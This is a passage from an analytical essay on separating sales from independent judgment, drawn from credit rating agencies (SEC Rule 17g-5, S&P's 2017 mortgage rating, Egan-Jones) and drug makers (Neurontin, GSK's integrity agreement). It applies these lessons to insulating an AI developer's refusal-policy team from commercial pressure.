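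Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, objected in The Wall Street Journal later that month. According to Cook, Levitt argued that the settlement was still needed to prevent tainted research, and focused on the loss of compulsory chaperoning. Even soon after the banks agreed to the settlement, Levitt had said in an interview for Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* that it meant little without a complete separation of research and investment banking.

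Levitt used an analyst's conduct in the Toys R Us affair as an example of the danger. Cook replied that the analyst worked for a firm outside the settlement, that FINRA's rules already prohibited the conduct, and that banks covered by the settlement had done the same thing. Cook is right that the settlement didn't prevent the conduct, but this is a weak argument for relaxing the restrictions, because FINRA's rules didn't prevent it either.

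Two SEC directors, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, also answered Levitt. According to Lofchie in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*, they called the settlement a provisional measure and its defense "nostalgia over progress", and argued that the current rules are broader and easier to enforce. Cook similarly points out that the SEC and FINRA have brought all their later cases on research conflicts under their own rules rather than the settlement. That may mean the settlement was redundant, but it may also mean that the banks mostly obeyed it or that regulators found it simpler to use rules that didn't require going back to court.

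Lofchie, a lawyer, thinks the SEC should go further and loosen the rules on analysts' pay and on which companies banks cover. He objects that the settlement never went through public comment or a cost-benefit analysis. That is a fair criticism of how regulators made the settlement, but it doesn't show that those protections are unnecessary.

The best evidence on affiliation bias ends in 2009, six years before Rule 2241, so it can't show whether the current rule is enough. It gives some support to Levitt's concern, because affiliation bias persisted at the banks that had only industry-wide rules. The former settlement banks now have only such rules too, so researchers can use the same measure to see whether those banks' analysts begin to favor clients again.

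## How do credit rating agencies keep sales away from ratings?

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and publishes the result as a grade, with AAA the safest. Investors rely on the grade, but the borrower usually pays for it, an arrangement called issuer-pays. This differs from Wall Street research, where companies paid banks for other services and hoped for favorable research as an extra.

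Just as borrowers pay the agencies that rate them, customers pay AI developers for models that may refuse their requests. In both businesses, outsiders bear much of the harm if a decision is too lenient, as when a pension fund buys an overrated bond. But a rating agency's reputation for strictness helps even its clients, because borrowers want a grade that investors will believe. A customer who wants a model to supply false approval dates gains little from the developer's reputation for refusing such requests.

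### Who may discuss the fee

Neither the United States nor the European Union has banned the issuer-pays model, in which borrowers pay for their own ratings. The main US restrictions are in the SEC's Rule 17g-5, which covers agencies registered with the SEC. An agency may charge a borrower it rates if it discloses the conflict and has written procedures to manage it. But the rule forbids some narrower conflicts however carefully the agency manages them, so the people who rate clients must not take part in sales.

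Paragraph (c)(6) of the rule bars an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating if anyone who helps to determine ratings, or to develop or approve rating methods, has negotiated, discussed or arranged the fee for it. Paragraph (c)(1) limits dependence on one client by barring an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating requested by a client that supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the last financial year. This matters mostly to small agencies such as Egan-Jones, since a single borrower is unlikely to supply that much of the revenue of S&P or Moody's, the two largest.

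Paragraph (c)(8) is the broadest. In the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, Congress told the SEC to stop sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings. The SEC first proposed barring anyone involved in sales from taking part in rating work. Critics objected that managers could still reward analysts for winning market share. S&P wanted to manage the conflict through its own procedures, and another agency, A.M. Best, wanted the ban to apply only if sales considerations had influenced a rating.

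The SEC sided mostly with the critics in 2014. Its final rule covers anyone at an agency who helps to determine or monitor a rating, or to develop or approve the methods behind it. The agency can't issue or maintain the rating if such a person takes part in sales or marketing, or is "influenced by sales or marketing considerations". A salesperson who tries to influence a rating can put the agency in breach, even if the analysts ignore the attempt. The SEC also warned agencies to look for less obvious influence, such as compliance staff who respond to clients' complaints by pressuring analysts.

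Analysts may still talk to clients about the analysis. They can also speak at conferences where potential clients are in the audience, as long as they don't promote the agency's services. If a client will grant only one meeting, the agency can send both analysts and salespeople, provided each group leaves the room while the other talks with the client. But an employee who tells a company what a rating would cost is taking part in sales.

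### The people who write the methods

For an AI developer, the most relevant part of (c)(8) is that it protects the writing of methods as well as individual ratings. A rating method is a general procedure for one kind of debt, which analysts apply to each deal. It might set out how large a loss the bonds must be able to survive to earn AAA. Refusal policy works in much the same way. The behavior-policy team writes a general rule, and other people, or the model, apply it to particular requests.

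If the rule protected only individual ratings, a salesperson could ask for a looser rating method, and analysts who followed it honestly could still give too many high grades. When SEC staff examined the three largest agencies after the subprime mortgage crisis, they found signs that employees responsible for winning business had told the colleagues who developed rating methods about their business concerns. Consumer groups also complained that agencies had delayed revising their models for fear of losing market share.

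Such a bias is hard to spot in any single rating, but it can do a lot of damage. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* discusses research on Moody's ratings of structured products, which are bonds backed by pools of loans. Rating these products was Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008. Moody's later downgraded them more than ten times as often as it upgraded them, and the article suggests that the most likely reason was optimistic assumptions in the rating models.

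If an AI developer adopted the equivalent of (c)(8), an account manager could not tell the behavior-policy team that the company was losing contracts because of the team's ban on altering approval dates. This would apply even if the account manager proposed a looser rule for all accounting customers without mentioning a particular one. The team would also have to ignore the lost contracts if it heard about them from somebody else.

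US law regulates who writes the agencies' rating methodologies. According to the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies*, the law gives the commission power over how agencies guard against conflicts of interest but prohibits it from regulating the methodologies themselves. Legislators could treat AI developers' refusal policies the same way. A regulator would check that salespeople had no part in writing the rules but would have no say in how strict they were, which would answer part of the worry about a government deciding what AI models may say.

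### What the European rules add

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) also bars analysts from starting or joining fee negotiations with a company they might rate. It also bars agencies from tying analysts' pay or performance evaluations to the amount of revenue from rated companies. Read literally, this could rule out even a bonus based on the agency's total revenue, since most of that comes from the companies it rates. The 2003 Wall Street settlement was looser, because it let analysts' pay reflect the whole bank's results.

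European rules on changing a rating method are stricter than any that AI developers must follow when they change a refusal policy. An agency that plans a material change must publish the proposal, explain its reasons and likely effects, and accept comments for a month. It must then publish the responses, unless the sender asks for confidentiality. Clients can still ask for a looser method, and may have good reasons, but the agency must usually publish the request.

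Each agency also needs a group that periodically reviews its methods. This group must be independent of the business lines that produce ratings, and it reports to board members. The board's independent members monitor how the methods develop. Their pay can't depend on the agency's business performance, they serve one fixed term of at most five years, and the agency can dismiss them only for misconduct or poor performance. This makes it easier for them to resist a chief executive than it would be for a director who hopes for reappointment.

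Other rules address relationships that build up over time. A lead analyst can work on the same client for no more than four years and must then wait two years before working on it again. If an analyst leaves to join a company they helped rate, the agency must review the analyst's work on that company from the previous two years. These rules partly address the problem that Horton and colleagues found on Wall Street, where analysts seemed to bias their forecasts in favor of potential employers. An AI developer that rotated staff this way might struggle to replace a specialist in biological risks every four years.

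The European Union also requires agencies to name every client that provides more than 5% of their annual revenue. This rule is milder than the American 10% ban because the agency can keep the client, but outsiders can see which ratings to examine more closely.

Small agencies can apply for relief from some of these requirements. In Europe, they must have fewer than 50 employees and show that other safeguards work. The SEC can exempt a small agency from (c)(8) case by case, although one critic argued that an agency too small to separate sales from ratings shouldn't qualify for registration. A young AI company with a handful of policy staff could ask for similar relief, and regulators would have to decide whether its models were as dangerous as a large company's.

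### Ten basis points at S&P

In July 2017 a company hired S&P and several other agencies to rate bonds backed by jumbo mortgages, which are home loans too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. S&P hadn't rated such a deal for more than two years. An S&P commercial employee who managed client relations called the job a "big win". The SEC's *In the Matter of S&P Global Ratings* (2022) describes what followed almost hour by hour.

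A deal like this has several classes of bonds. The lower classes absorb losses on the mortgages first, which protects the "super senior" class at the top. As homeowners pay off their loans, fewer remain, so a default on one large loan does more damage. S&P's written method therefore required a minimum amount of this protection, called a floor, before the top class could get a AAA rating. S&P measured the floor in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On a $500 million pool of loans, ten basis points would be $500,000.

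The deal had a floor of 65 basis points throughout, but S&P's analysts changed their answer four times.

| Date in 2017 | What the analysts concluded | AAA for the top class? |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | The method requires 60 basis points (a miscalculation) | Yes |
| August 4 | The method requires 75 | No |
| August 7 | It requires 75, but another feature of the deal makes up for the shortfall | Yes |
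| August 8 | The deal needs a floor of 75 after all | No |
| August 9 | The other feature supplies the missing 10 | Yes |

When the analysts admitted their mistake on August 4, the client called S&P's commercial employees. The employees said the client had threatened to drop S&P from the deal and end the relationship on mortgage bonds indefinitely. They emailed the analysts the same day. As S&P's policy required, the message went first to the compliance department, whose staff acted as chaperones. The employees wrote that the client had already sold 92% of the offering and would decide by the next day whether to go ahead without S&P.

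A compliance official deleted a sentence warning of "major ramifications" for S&P's entry into this market, but another then sent the analysts the full version. At about ten that night, the two groups discussed the rating on a chaperoned call.

The client then dropped S&P from the lower classes of bonds but kept it for the top two. It urged the analysts to give credit for a "trigger", a feature that would change the order of payments under certain conditions. Over the weekend, an analyst asked for advice from the criteria group, the staff who explain how to apply S&P's written methods. A commercial employee emailed the same adviser, again through compliance, to stress that the client needed a quick answer. The adviser told the analysts they could use their judgment, and on Monday the analysts confirmed the AAA rating in writing.

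On Tuesday S&P's staff realized that the analysts might have misunderstood the advice. An analyst told the client that the deal needed 75 basis points after all, and the client, which had already revised its documents, threatened to sue. The senior adviser then clarified that the analysts could use judgment to choose economic scenarios for testing the trigger, but not to decide how much protection the method required.

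The analysts worked through the night on different scenarios. That evening S&P's chief credit officer asked whether they had run one "to find the 10". They concluded that the trigger would supply the missing ten basis points if at least a modest downturn came within 15 years. S&P's official forecasts covered only three to five years, so the analysts studied past economic cycles and decided that such a downturn was likely. A committee approved the ratings unanimously on August 9, shortly before the client priced the bonds. That day a compliance official had removed a line about the deal's "sensitivity" from another commercial email, but a colleague again sent the analysts the original.

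The AAA rating may have been right. A modest downturn within 15 years is a plausible assumption, and S&P explained its reasoning about the trigger in a public report on August 14. An internal review group found that the analysts had not misapplied the method, but it disagreed with how they had used their judgment. The analysts had assumed a downturn when they tested the trigger and a milder economy when they estimated losses on the loans, and each assumption made AAA easier to reach. Before they began, they had also known exactly how many basis points they needed. An engineer would be in much the same position if asked to find, by tomorrow, a reading of the refusal policy that lets an accounting agent change approval dates.

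The SEC found that the content, urgency, number and timing of the messages had made the commercial employees participants in the rating. Because (c)(8) forbids that participation, the SEC didn't have to decide whether the pressure had changed the rating. S&P reported itself to the SEC and settled without admitting or denying the findings, agreeing to pay $2.5 million and withdraw the ratings.

### What the chaperones missed

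S&P's chaperones were present for every exchange between the commercial employees and the analysts, but the pressure still reached the analysts. The chaperones carelessly failed to keep lines redacted on two occasions, but better redaction would not have solved the problem. Most of what the analysts read was true and some of it was useful, such as the date by which the client needed an answer, but for five days these permitted messages also reminded them what a "no" would cost. Chaperones also cannot screen messages that staff exchange on private phones.

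Some of the pressure came directly from the client, which threatened to sue during a call with the analysts. No barrier inside S&P could have stopped that. S&P had given the client a wrong number and then reversed itself repeatedly while the client was trying to sell the bonds, so the complaint was legitimate and somebody at S&P had to listen to it.

The 10% limit on revenue from one client would probably not have helped either. S&P had rated nothing for this client since early 2015, so the client probably supplied far less than 10% of S&P's revenue. The client had influence because of the business it might bring. An AI developer trying to enter a new industry could be influenced in the same way by its first large customer there.

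S&P later changed its policy so that once analysts start work on a new rating, commercial employees can't communicate with them about it until S&P releases the rating. The only exception is for chaperoned conversations with certain senior analytical managers. A client's complaint can therefore reach a manager, but not the person doing the calculation. Under a similar rule at an AI developer, an account manager could still tell the head of the behavior-policy team that an agent was refusing honest date corrections, but the engineer writing the training examples would not hear from the account manager several times a day before a contract deadline.

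Pressure can also begin when analysts join the sales effort. At Morningstar, a smaller agency, the head of business development told analysts to identify potential clients and pursue them with calls, meetings and offers of preliminary ratings, according to the SEC (2020). One analyst wrote a commentary to win a particular company's business, and the company later hired Morningstar. Morningstar paid $3.5 million to settle the case, $1 million more than S&P, and like S&P did not admit or deny the findings. An AI developer could drift into the same practice by bringing its policy specialists to sales meetings to reassure a nervous customer. The specialists would be answering legitimate questions, but they would also start to feel responsible for winning the contract.

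### Do agencies still favor the clients who pay?

The S&P and Morningstar cases came to light because one agency reported itself and the SEC investigated. To find out whether leniency is more common, researchers have to examine the ratings. Herpfer and Maturana's *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* uses loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Disney arranged one in 2005 for up to $2.25 billion. A downgrade from A+ to A would have left the interest rate unchanged, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost the company up to about $225,000 a year. Under the agencies' guidelines, analysts are supposed to ignore such effects on the borrower.

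The study covered 1,988 loans to 510 companies from 2000 to 2016 and compared each company with itself at different times. In an average quarter, the chance of a downgrade was about 2.6%. When a downgrade would have raised the client's interest rate by about 0.12 percentage points more (one standard deviation), that chance fell by about one-fourth. The agencies were especially lenient toward clients likely to bring in more revenue, such as companies rated below investment grade. In 2020 these companies accounted for 19% of Moody's corporate ratings but 36% of its revenue from corporate ratings.

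More innocent explanations fit the evidence less well. When commodity prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015, everyone could see that oil and mining companies were in trouble, yet the agencies still mostly downgraded those that a downgrade would cost little. That is hard to explain by companies with more to lose being better at hiding bad news. The leniency also wasn't greatest for companies about to lose their investment-grade rating, as it should have been if agencies were holding back for fear of pushing weak companies into a crisis. And the pattern disappeared in loans whose interest rate depended on accounting ratios instead of credit ratings.

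The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the problem, because they charged more interest when the terms gave agencies more reason to be lenient. Investors who later bought the loans demanded less compensation for this risk, so the leniency probably harmed them most.

The study doesn't show how the leniency arises, and it could arise without a salesperson's involvement. An analyst separated from sales no longer gets reminders from salespeople, but still knows who pays the agency and can find out what a downgrade would cost. Herpfer and Maturana also have too little data from after 2014 to show whether (c)(8) reduced the bias.

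Selling other services to the same client can have a similar influence. Money and Banking describes a study by Baghai and Becker of agencies in India, where regulators began requiring disclosure of such business in 2010. Agencies that sold other services to a company rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't (one notch is a single step on the scale, such as from A- to A). Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others in the same broad rating category, so the higher ratings don't seem to reflect better information. Rule 17g-5 partly covers this, because its definition of sales includes other products of the agency and its affiliates. An AI developer with a similar rule would have to count a customer's spending on all the developer's products, not only on the model whose refusals were in dispute.

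Promotions are another way to reward leniency. Kisgen, Osborn and Reuter (2016), in *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, tracked the careers of 177 Moody's analysts using the names and job titles on more than 40,000 of the agency's reports from 2002 to 2011. They judged accuracy partly by whether S&P later moved its rating toward the analyst's. Accurate analysts were more likely to be promoted, which suggests that Moody's valued good work. But analysts who often downgraded companies below S&P's rating were 27% to 41% less likely to be promoted than others.

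Moody's seems to have particularly disliked downgrades that surprised the market. Analysts whose downgrades came with the steepest falls in share prices were about half as likely as others to be promoted the next year, although those downgrades probably contained the most valuable news. A company was also more likely to get a new analyst in the year after a downgrade. Kisgen and colleagues found no sign that Moody's rewarded excessive optimism, so analysts who wanted promotion were safest being accurate without being the first to report bad news.

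These data also predate (c)(8), and they don't show that anyone from sales influenced the promotions. That makes the result more worrying for an AI developer, because it could ban sales bonuses and still promote fewer of the people who often objected to a launch or a customer's request. Each decision might look reasonable, since such people can be difficult colleagues. The bias would show up only if someone compared several years of promotions with each person's objections.

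## How do drug companies keep medical staff apart from sales?

Drug companies send both sales representatives and medical science liaisons to see the same doctors. Sales representatives promote the company's drugs. Liaisons are the field staff of medical affairs, a separate department that answers doctors' scientific questions, and they usually have a doctorate in medicine, pharmacy or a science. They aren't supposed to sell, even though they spend their working lives with customers, whereas a rating agency can keep its analysts out of sales meetings.

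The distinction matters most for unapproved uses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each drug sold in the United States for particular conditions. Doctors may prescribe it for other conditions (off-label use), but the company may not promote it for those uses. Suppose a neurologist wonders whether an epilepsy drug would help a patient with nerve pain. A sales representative can't argue that it would, and passes the question to medical affairs. A liaison can then discuss the trials with the doctor, including any that failed.

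### Neurontin

The FDA approved Neurontin, a drug made by Warner-Lambert's Parke-Davis division, in December 1993 as an add-on treatment for adults with epilepsy. Epilepsy sales soon leveled off while the company was spending heavily on two big drugs it hadn't launched yet. According to the Department of Justice's 2004 *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States*, Parke-Davis responded by making growth in "emerging uses" such as pain and bipolar disorder a formal marketing goal, and it chose not to ask the FDA to approve those uses. Approval would have let makers of generic Neurontin compete with pregabalin, a similar drug that Parke-Davis was developing. In May 1997 senior management overruled the company's marketing executives, who had wanted to apply for approval for some kinds of pain.

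Parke-Davis introduced medical liaisons in late 1995 and formally kept them separate from sales. They belonged to the Medical and Scientific Affairs department, their managers reported to its head, and they were allowed to discuss unapproved uses only if a doctor asked first. But they worked alongside sales representatives in the company's five regional sales units, and headquarters hardly supervised them. Their own medical managers also pushed them to sell. The associate medical director for the northeast told them in a recorded message that "we want to sell Neurontin on pain".

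In another recorded message, a liaison told sales staff how to arrange a visit. The representative gets the doctor to want to know more about Neurontin for pain, then offers to bring in a researcher from medical affairs. After the liaison presents the data, the representative sums up and asks for the doctor's business, which the liaison said "is something we can't do". The representative comes back within a week or two to ask again. The regional business director introduced the message as advice on how to coordinate liaison visits and "keep them quote legal".

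This routine almost complied with the rule, because the doctor had asked a question and the liaison hadn't asked for a sale. An account manager at an AI developer could similarly coach a customer to describe a demand for looser limits as a technical fault, so that it looks like an ordinary report to the behavior-policy team.

The liaisons' apparent independence also made them better at selling. Doctors who refused to see sales representatives would see a liaison, because they took liaisons for neutral scientists. Parke-Davis told one liaison, David Franklin, to introduce himself as a neurology specialist doing research on epilepsy, though he had a doctorate in biochemistry and no clinical experience. Former employees also told investigators that the company had instructed liaisons not to mention that the body excreted doses above 3,600 milligrams a day, because higher doses meant higher sales.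 A separation in name only can therefore be worse than none, since customers are more likely to trust staff who seem independent of sales.

Parke-Davis sales representatives had targets for Neurontin prescriptions. Those who missed them went on a three-month improvement plan, then on probation, and could then lose their jobs. According to a company that collects data on sales visits, an unapproved use of the drug was the main message in 30% to 50% of the representatives' visits to doctors. Prosecutors found no evidence that Parke-Davis had disciplined anyone for promoting unapproved uses before the investigation.

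Off-label uses grew from about 15% of Neurontin's use in 1994 to 94% in 2002. Prosecutors acknowledged that marketing didn't cause all of that growth. Some of the prescribing also turned out to be justified, since the FDA later approved the drug for pain after shingles. But in one study of bipolar disorder that Parke-Davis sponsored, a placebo worked as well as Neurontin or better. The company also kept promoting Neurontin as the only drug an epilepsy patient needed after the FDA rejected that use in August 1997.

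Franklin sued in 1996 under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer had bought in 2000, agreed to plead guilty to two felony counts and pay more than $430 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004). The sum included a $240 million criminal fine. Franklin received about $24.6 million.

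Warner-Lambert admitted selling the drug for unapproved uses without adequate directions. It did not plead guilty to misleading doctors, and it disagreed with prosecutors about whether it was liable for that. The account of the liaisons therefore comes from the prosecution, although much of it consists of the company's own voicemail messages.

The lawsuit also made public thousands of internal documents, which Michael Steinman, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and his colleagues analyzed in *Narrative review* (2006). One researcher read them all, about 8,000 pages according to HealthDay's *Drug promotion for off label gabapentin examined*, and the others checked a selection. They found that Parke-Davis had used continuing education for doctors, research and journal articles to promote the drug, and had planned to suppress unfavorable study results. Franklin's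 side had submitted most of the documents, so they may overstate how much of the company's scientific work was marketing.

Parke-Davis had run these activities as part of its marketing plan. At two "consultants" meetings in April 1996, one at a Florida beach resort and one in Aspen, the company paid doctors to attend talks on unapproved uses. It listed the real subjects on an internal agenda and gave the doctors a vaguer one. On another occasion, when a speaker planned to say something unfavorable, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would highlight the drug's benefits.

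Steinman described a "concerted effort" to market Neurontin through activities that doctors usually see as unbiased (UCSF, *Drug company documents now web reveal hidden marketing campaign*, 2006). His group called for new strategies to keep scientific and commercial activity separate. Three years later, Steinman and a colleague wrote that the Neurontin campaign "was, and is, typical" of the industry (Tokar, *UCSF VA researchers call drug company deceptions typical*, 2009). One company's files can't establish that, but Parke-Davis was not alone: Shapiro (2016) puts regulatory settlements over off-label promotion at more than $12 billion since 2004.

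### Who requires the separation

In the United States, most of the pressure on drug companies to keep medical staff apart from sales comes from voluntary guidance, which companies ignore at some risk of prosecution. No single law sets out how to do it. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, who investigates fraud against public health programs, advised drug manufacturers in the Federal Register (2003) to separate the staff who award educational grants from sales and marketing. A company that gives grants to its biggest hospital customers is in effect paying for sales. The inspector general therefore wanted companies to award grants by objective criteria that ignore past and expected purchases, and to give up control over the speakers and content of the courses they fund.

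The guidance likewise calls research contracts that originate with sales staff "particularly suspect", and it lists studies that no scientific department has reviewed among other warning signs. It also tells companies to look carefully at how they pay "white coat" marketers, whose professional standing gives them unusual influence over doctors. Franklin, who posed as a neurology specialist, would have been a good example of one.

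By September 2003, most large drug companies had responded by starting to review their sales practices, according to *Operationalizing the Guidance* (Bentivoglio, 2003). Senate Finance Committee staff later found that manufacturers had taken steps to separate grants from marketing, but the staff relied on the manufacturers' own accounts.

A company also needs someone to enforce the separation between medical staff and sales. The 2003 guidance recommended a compliance officer with direct access to the chief executive and the board, but didn't specify the officer's exact place in the company. The inspector general's 2023 guidance goes further by recommending that compliance officers report directly to the chief executive or the board, and neither lead nor report to the legal or finance department, according to Arnold & Porter's *OIG Publishes General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023). This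 is probably because a general counsel has to defend the company and may prefer not to have a problem written down. The 2023 guidance is also voluntary, and it protects the people who check on medical affairs but not the liaisons themselves.

European law requires drug companies to have a medical function but does little to keep it independent of sales. Article 98 of the European Union's Directive 2001/83 requires every company that markets a medicine to have a scientific service in charge of information about it. The service must also make sure that the company's advertising is lawful and its sales representatives are properly trained. The article doesn't specify whom the head of the service should report to, so a company could comply even if that person reported to a sales executive.

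PhRMA, the American drug companies' trade group, adopted a code on dealings with doctors in 2002. The inspector general said in 2003 that following the code would substantially reduce a company's legal risk but would not guarantee protection. Since 2009, the code has also included a rule that members keep sales and marketing out of decisions about grants for medical education.

It has never been clear what companies may say about unapproved uses. When Warner-Lambert settled, Pink Sheet (2004), a trade publication, complained that the agreement didn't define "improper" promotion and that court rulings on free speech had blurred the line further. In January 2025 the FDA issued final guidance that lets companies raise unapproved uses with doctors without waiting to be asked. The studies they share should be scientifically sound, and companies should disclose the studies' limitations, state that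 the FDA hasn't approved the use, and keep the material separate from advertising. If a company follows this advice, the FDA doesn't intend to treat the communication alone as evidence of illegal promotion. Whether the doctor asked first now matters less, which may be an improvement, since Parke-Davis had shown how easily a representative can prompt the question.

### The agreement that bound GSK

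The most detailed rules are in settlement agreements, each of which binds one company for a few years. In July 2012 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to resolve allegations of fraud and of failing to report safety data (Department of Justice, *Documents and Resources from the July 2, 2012 GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) Press Conference*, 2012). GSK also signed a *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG). The agreement ran until the end of 2017 and required outside reviewers to check GSK's compliance.

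Under the agreement, GSK's sales staff had to refer every question about an unapproved use to medical affairs. When a doctor asked a representative for written information, the representative had to get the doctor's signature confirming what the request was and that nobody had solicited it. The signature is weak protection, because a doctor will probably sign even if the representative skillfully prompted the question.

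GSK also had to keep a database of every inquiry to medical affairs, a requirement that is harder to evade. Each entry recorded the date, who asked, what they asked, whether it concerned an unapproved use, what GSK sent in reply, and the name of any GSK representative known to have dealt with that doctor. Suppose most representatives' doctors send two or three questions a month about using an epilepsy drug for pain, but one representative's doctors send 40. Each of the 40 might look spontaneous, but together they suggest that the representative is prompting them.

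The agreement also barred sales and marketing staff, with limited exceptions, from taking part in designing, conducting or publishing the studies that GSK sponsored. It required the company to have written rules on when medical staff could join sales representatives in meetings with doctors, and on what they could do there. It didn't forbid such meetings, although Parke-Davis's liaisons and representatives had worked together in this way.

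### Liaisons' managers and pay

Liaisons usually report to regional medical directors, who report to a chief medical officer or the head of medical affairs. Some companies, particularly small ones, put medical affairs under the executive in charge of sales. At Parke-Davis, liaisons officially reported to the medical side, but this made no difference because the sales units controlled their daily work. An AI developer could repeat that mistake by moving its behavior-policy team to a new department while product managers still decide what the team does each week.

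GSK's agreement added a second reporting line. Medical affairs had its own deputy compliance officer, who reported to the company's compliance officer rather than to the head of medical affairs. The compliance officer addressed the board at least once a quarter and reported to a senior vice president for ethics, who reported to the chief executive. The head of medical affairs had to certify every year that the department was obeying the rules, or explain in writing why not. But the committee that supported the compliance officer included senior executives from sales and marketing as well as medical affairs, and GSK's president was one of its two chairs.

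A liaison typically earns a salary and a bonus that depends on personal objectives and the company's overall results, but not on prescriptions in the liaison's region. The personal objectives can still serve sales. For example, a liaison with no sales quota may have a target of 20 meetings a month with influential specialists, and sales staff may influence which specialists are chosen. GSK's agreement required pay policies that would not push employees, including those in medical affairs, toward improper promotion, but it left the pay formula to the company.

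### GSK's experiment with sales pay

GSK also tried to reduce the pressure by changing how it paid its sales force. In 2011 it started a program in the United States called Patient First, which ended bonuses based on individual sales targets for representatives who visited prescribers. It evaluated them instead on business acumen, their dealings with customers and their scientific knowledge, according to Policy & Medicine's *GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) Settlement and Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2012). The 2012 agreement required GSK to keep the program, or something equivalent, until the end of 2017. GSK also couldn't discipline representatives over sales volume in their own territories, a practice Parke-Davis had used.

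Representatives' pay still depended partly on how the wider business performed, but that is a much weaker incentive than pay tied to their own sales. If one representative in a group of 40 with equal sales raises their own sales by 10%, the group's total rises by only 0.25%. An illegal pitch that wins a few prescriptions therefore hardly affects that representative's bonus.

In December 2013, GSK (2013) announced that it would drop individual sales targets in every country by early 2015. It said the American program had significantly improved customer satisfaction but gave no figures. Even if satisfaction did improve, it is a poor measure of whether representatives had stopped promoting unapproved uses, because a doctor may be satisfied with a representative who promotes them illegally.

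The program was awkward to run. In spring 2015, after feedback from American sales staff, GSK halted some of its training for a review and paid those staff target bonuses for part of the year, according to BioSpace's *GlaxoSmithKline Updates U.S. Sales Incentive Program Amid Layoffs*. BloombergQuint reported in *Glaxo changes how it pays sales reps as drugmaker bets on cancer* that few competitors followed GSK's example.

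GSK partly reversed the policy in 2019. Reuters' *GSK to change incentives for sales representatives* (2019) called the change "a cautious return" to performance bonuses. The company's full statement, in Pharma's Almanac's *GSK Announces Changes to Their Sales Representative Incentive Program*, gives competition for staff as the main reason. GSK was moving into cancer and other specialist drugs, where experienced representatives are scarce, and its rivals still rewarded individual sales.

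| | Before July 2019 | From July 2019 in the US, UK and Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Split of pay | 75% fixed, 25% variable | The same |
| Specialist drugs | Targets for large groups | Individual targets, with a higher maximum bonus |
| Primary care and vaccines | Targets for large groups | Targets for smaller groups |

GSK expected that about a fifth of its sales force worldwide might eventually return to individual targets. It added safeguards, including spot checks, monitoring of sales data for signs of abuse, and loss of the bonus for anyone who broke the rules.

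This is fairly good evidence that a company struggles to keep a costly restraint that its competitors don't share. But competition may not have been the only cause, because GSK had a new chief executive, Emma Walmsley, and its legal duty to keep Patient First had expired 18 months earlier. A company that wants to raise sales also has an obvious reason to blame competitors. Still, if competition was only an excuse, it's odd that GSK kept group targets for primary care and vaccines, where it could have raised sales the same way.

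For an AI developer, the experiment is mainly a warning about sales pay. A developer that stopped paying account managers bonuses for renewals might lose them to a rival, as GSK feared. It could keep the bonuses and protect the behavior-policy team in other ways, but salespeople would still have a strong personal reason to try to get a refusal rule changed.

### Did separation change conduct?

The evidence that separation changed what liaisons tell doctors is thin, much thinner than the evidence on Wall Street analysts. Analysts publish their ratings, so researchers could compare banks' ratings before and after the 2003 settlement. Liaisons mostly talk to doctors in private, and companies have little reason to release the records. A good study would compare what liaisons told doctors at companies with strict and loose separation, or at one company before and after it moved its liaisons out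 of the sales units.

The settlements since 2004 are also inconclusive. They show that promotion of unapproved uses was widespread, but they often concern conduct from many years earlier. GSK's 2012 guilty plea, for example, covered promotion of two antidepressants mostly between 1998 and 2003. Fewer cases in later years wouldn't prove much, because free-speech rulings have made such cases harder to bring.

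There is better evidence that contact with sales staff influences judgment. A study partly funded by the US National Institutes of Health examined academic medical centers that restricted visits from sales representatives. It covered 16.1 million prescriptions and found a modest decline in prescribing of the drugs that representatives had been promoting. The medical centers imposed the restrictions on their suppliers, so the study did not directly test barriers inside a company. But it suggests that limiting contact can affect the decisions even of professionals who believe they decide independently.

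### What liaisons bring back

A company can keep medical staff apart from sales and still learn from its customers. A neurologist may tell a liaison that older patients are getting dizzy at the usual dose, or that the approved instructions don't cover a common situation. The liaison, who has no sale to protect, can take this to the company's scientists. In Europe, Article 93 of Directive 2001/83 also requires sales representatives to tell the company's scientific service what they hear about the use of the drugs they promote, especially side effects. GSK's inquiry database could serve the same purpose, because 50 doctors asking the same question may reveal a gap in the evidence.

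A list of doctors curious about an unapproved use is also a list of sales prospects. In 1994 Parke-Davis's regional units learned that some doctors were trying Neurontin for conditions other than epilepsy. A research department might have used this information to plan trials, but the units' job was to sell, and their managers saw a market. If an AI developer had staff gather similar information about where its models refuse too much, it would have to decide who else could read their notes.

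## What happens when one executive controls both revenue and policy?

A company can keep its salespeople away from its analysts or scientists and still have both groups report to the same executive, their common superior. At Egan-Jones, a small credit rating agency, the owner dealt with an angry client and then voted on that client's rating. Google put its head of advertising in charge of search as well. At xAI, Elon Musk wanted looser limits on the company's chatbot and got them. The link to revenue is clearest at Egan-Jones and least clear at xAI.

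### The owner who voted

Sean Egan founded Egan-Jones and owned all of it. In the summer of 2019 he was its president, chief executive, board chairman and head of ratings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2022) describes the firm's written rules, which were sensible. Under them, a client relationship manager on the business side handled fees and complaints, and the ratings group could discuss only ratings with clients. An analyst proposed each rating to a committee of at least two other people, and a majority of them had to approve it.

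On July 11, 2019, a client hired Egan-Jones to rate a real estate deal, a job that usually took about five days. The relationship manager forgot to pass the request on, and the firm didn't notice until July 23. On July 31 the client called the delay "beyond ridiculous", demanded the rating by five that afternoon, and threatened to take its business elsewhere.

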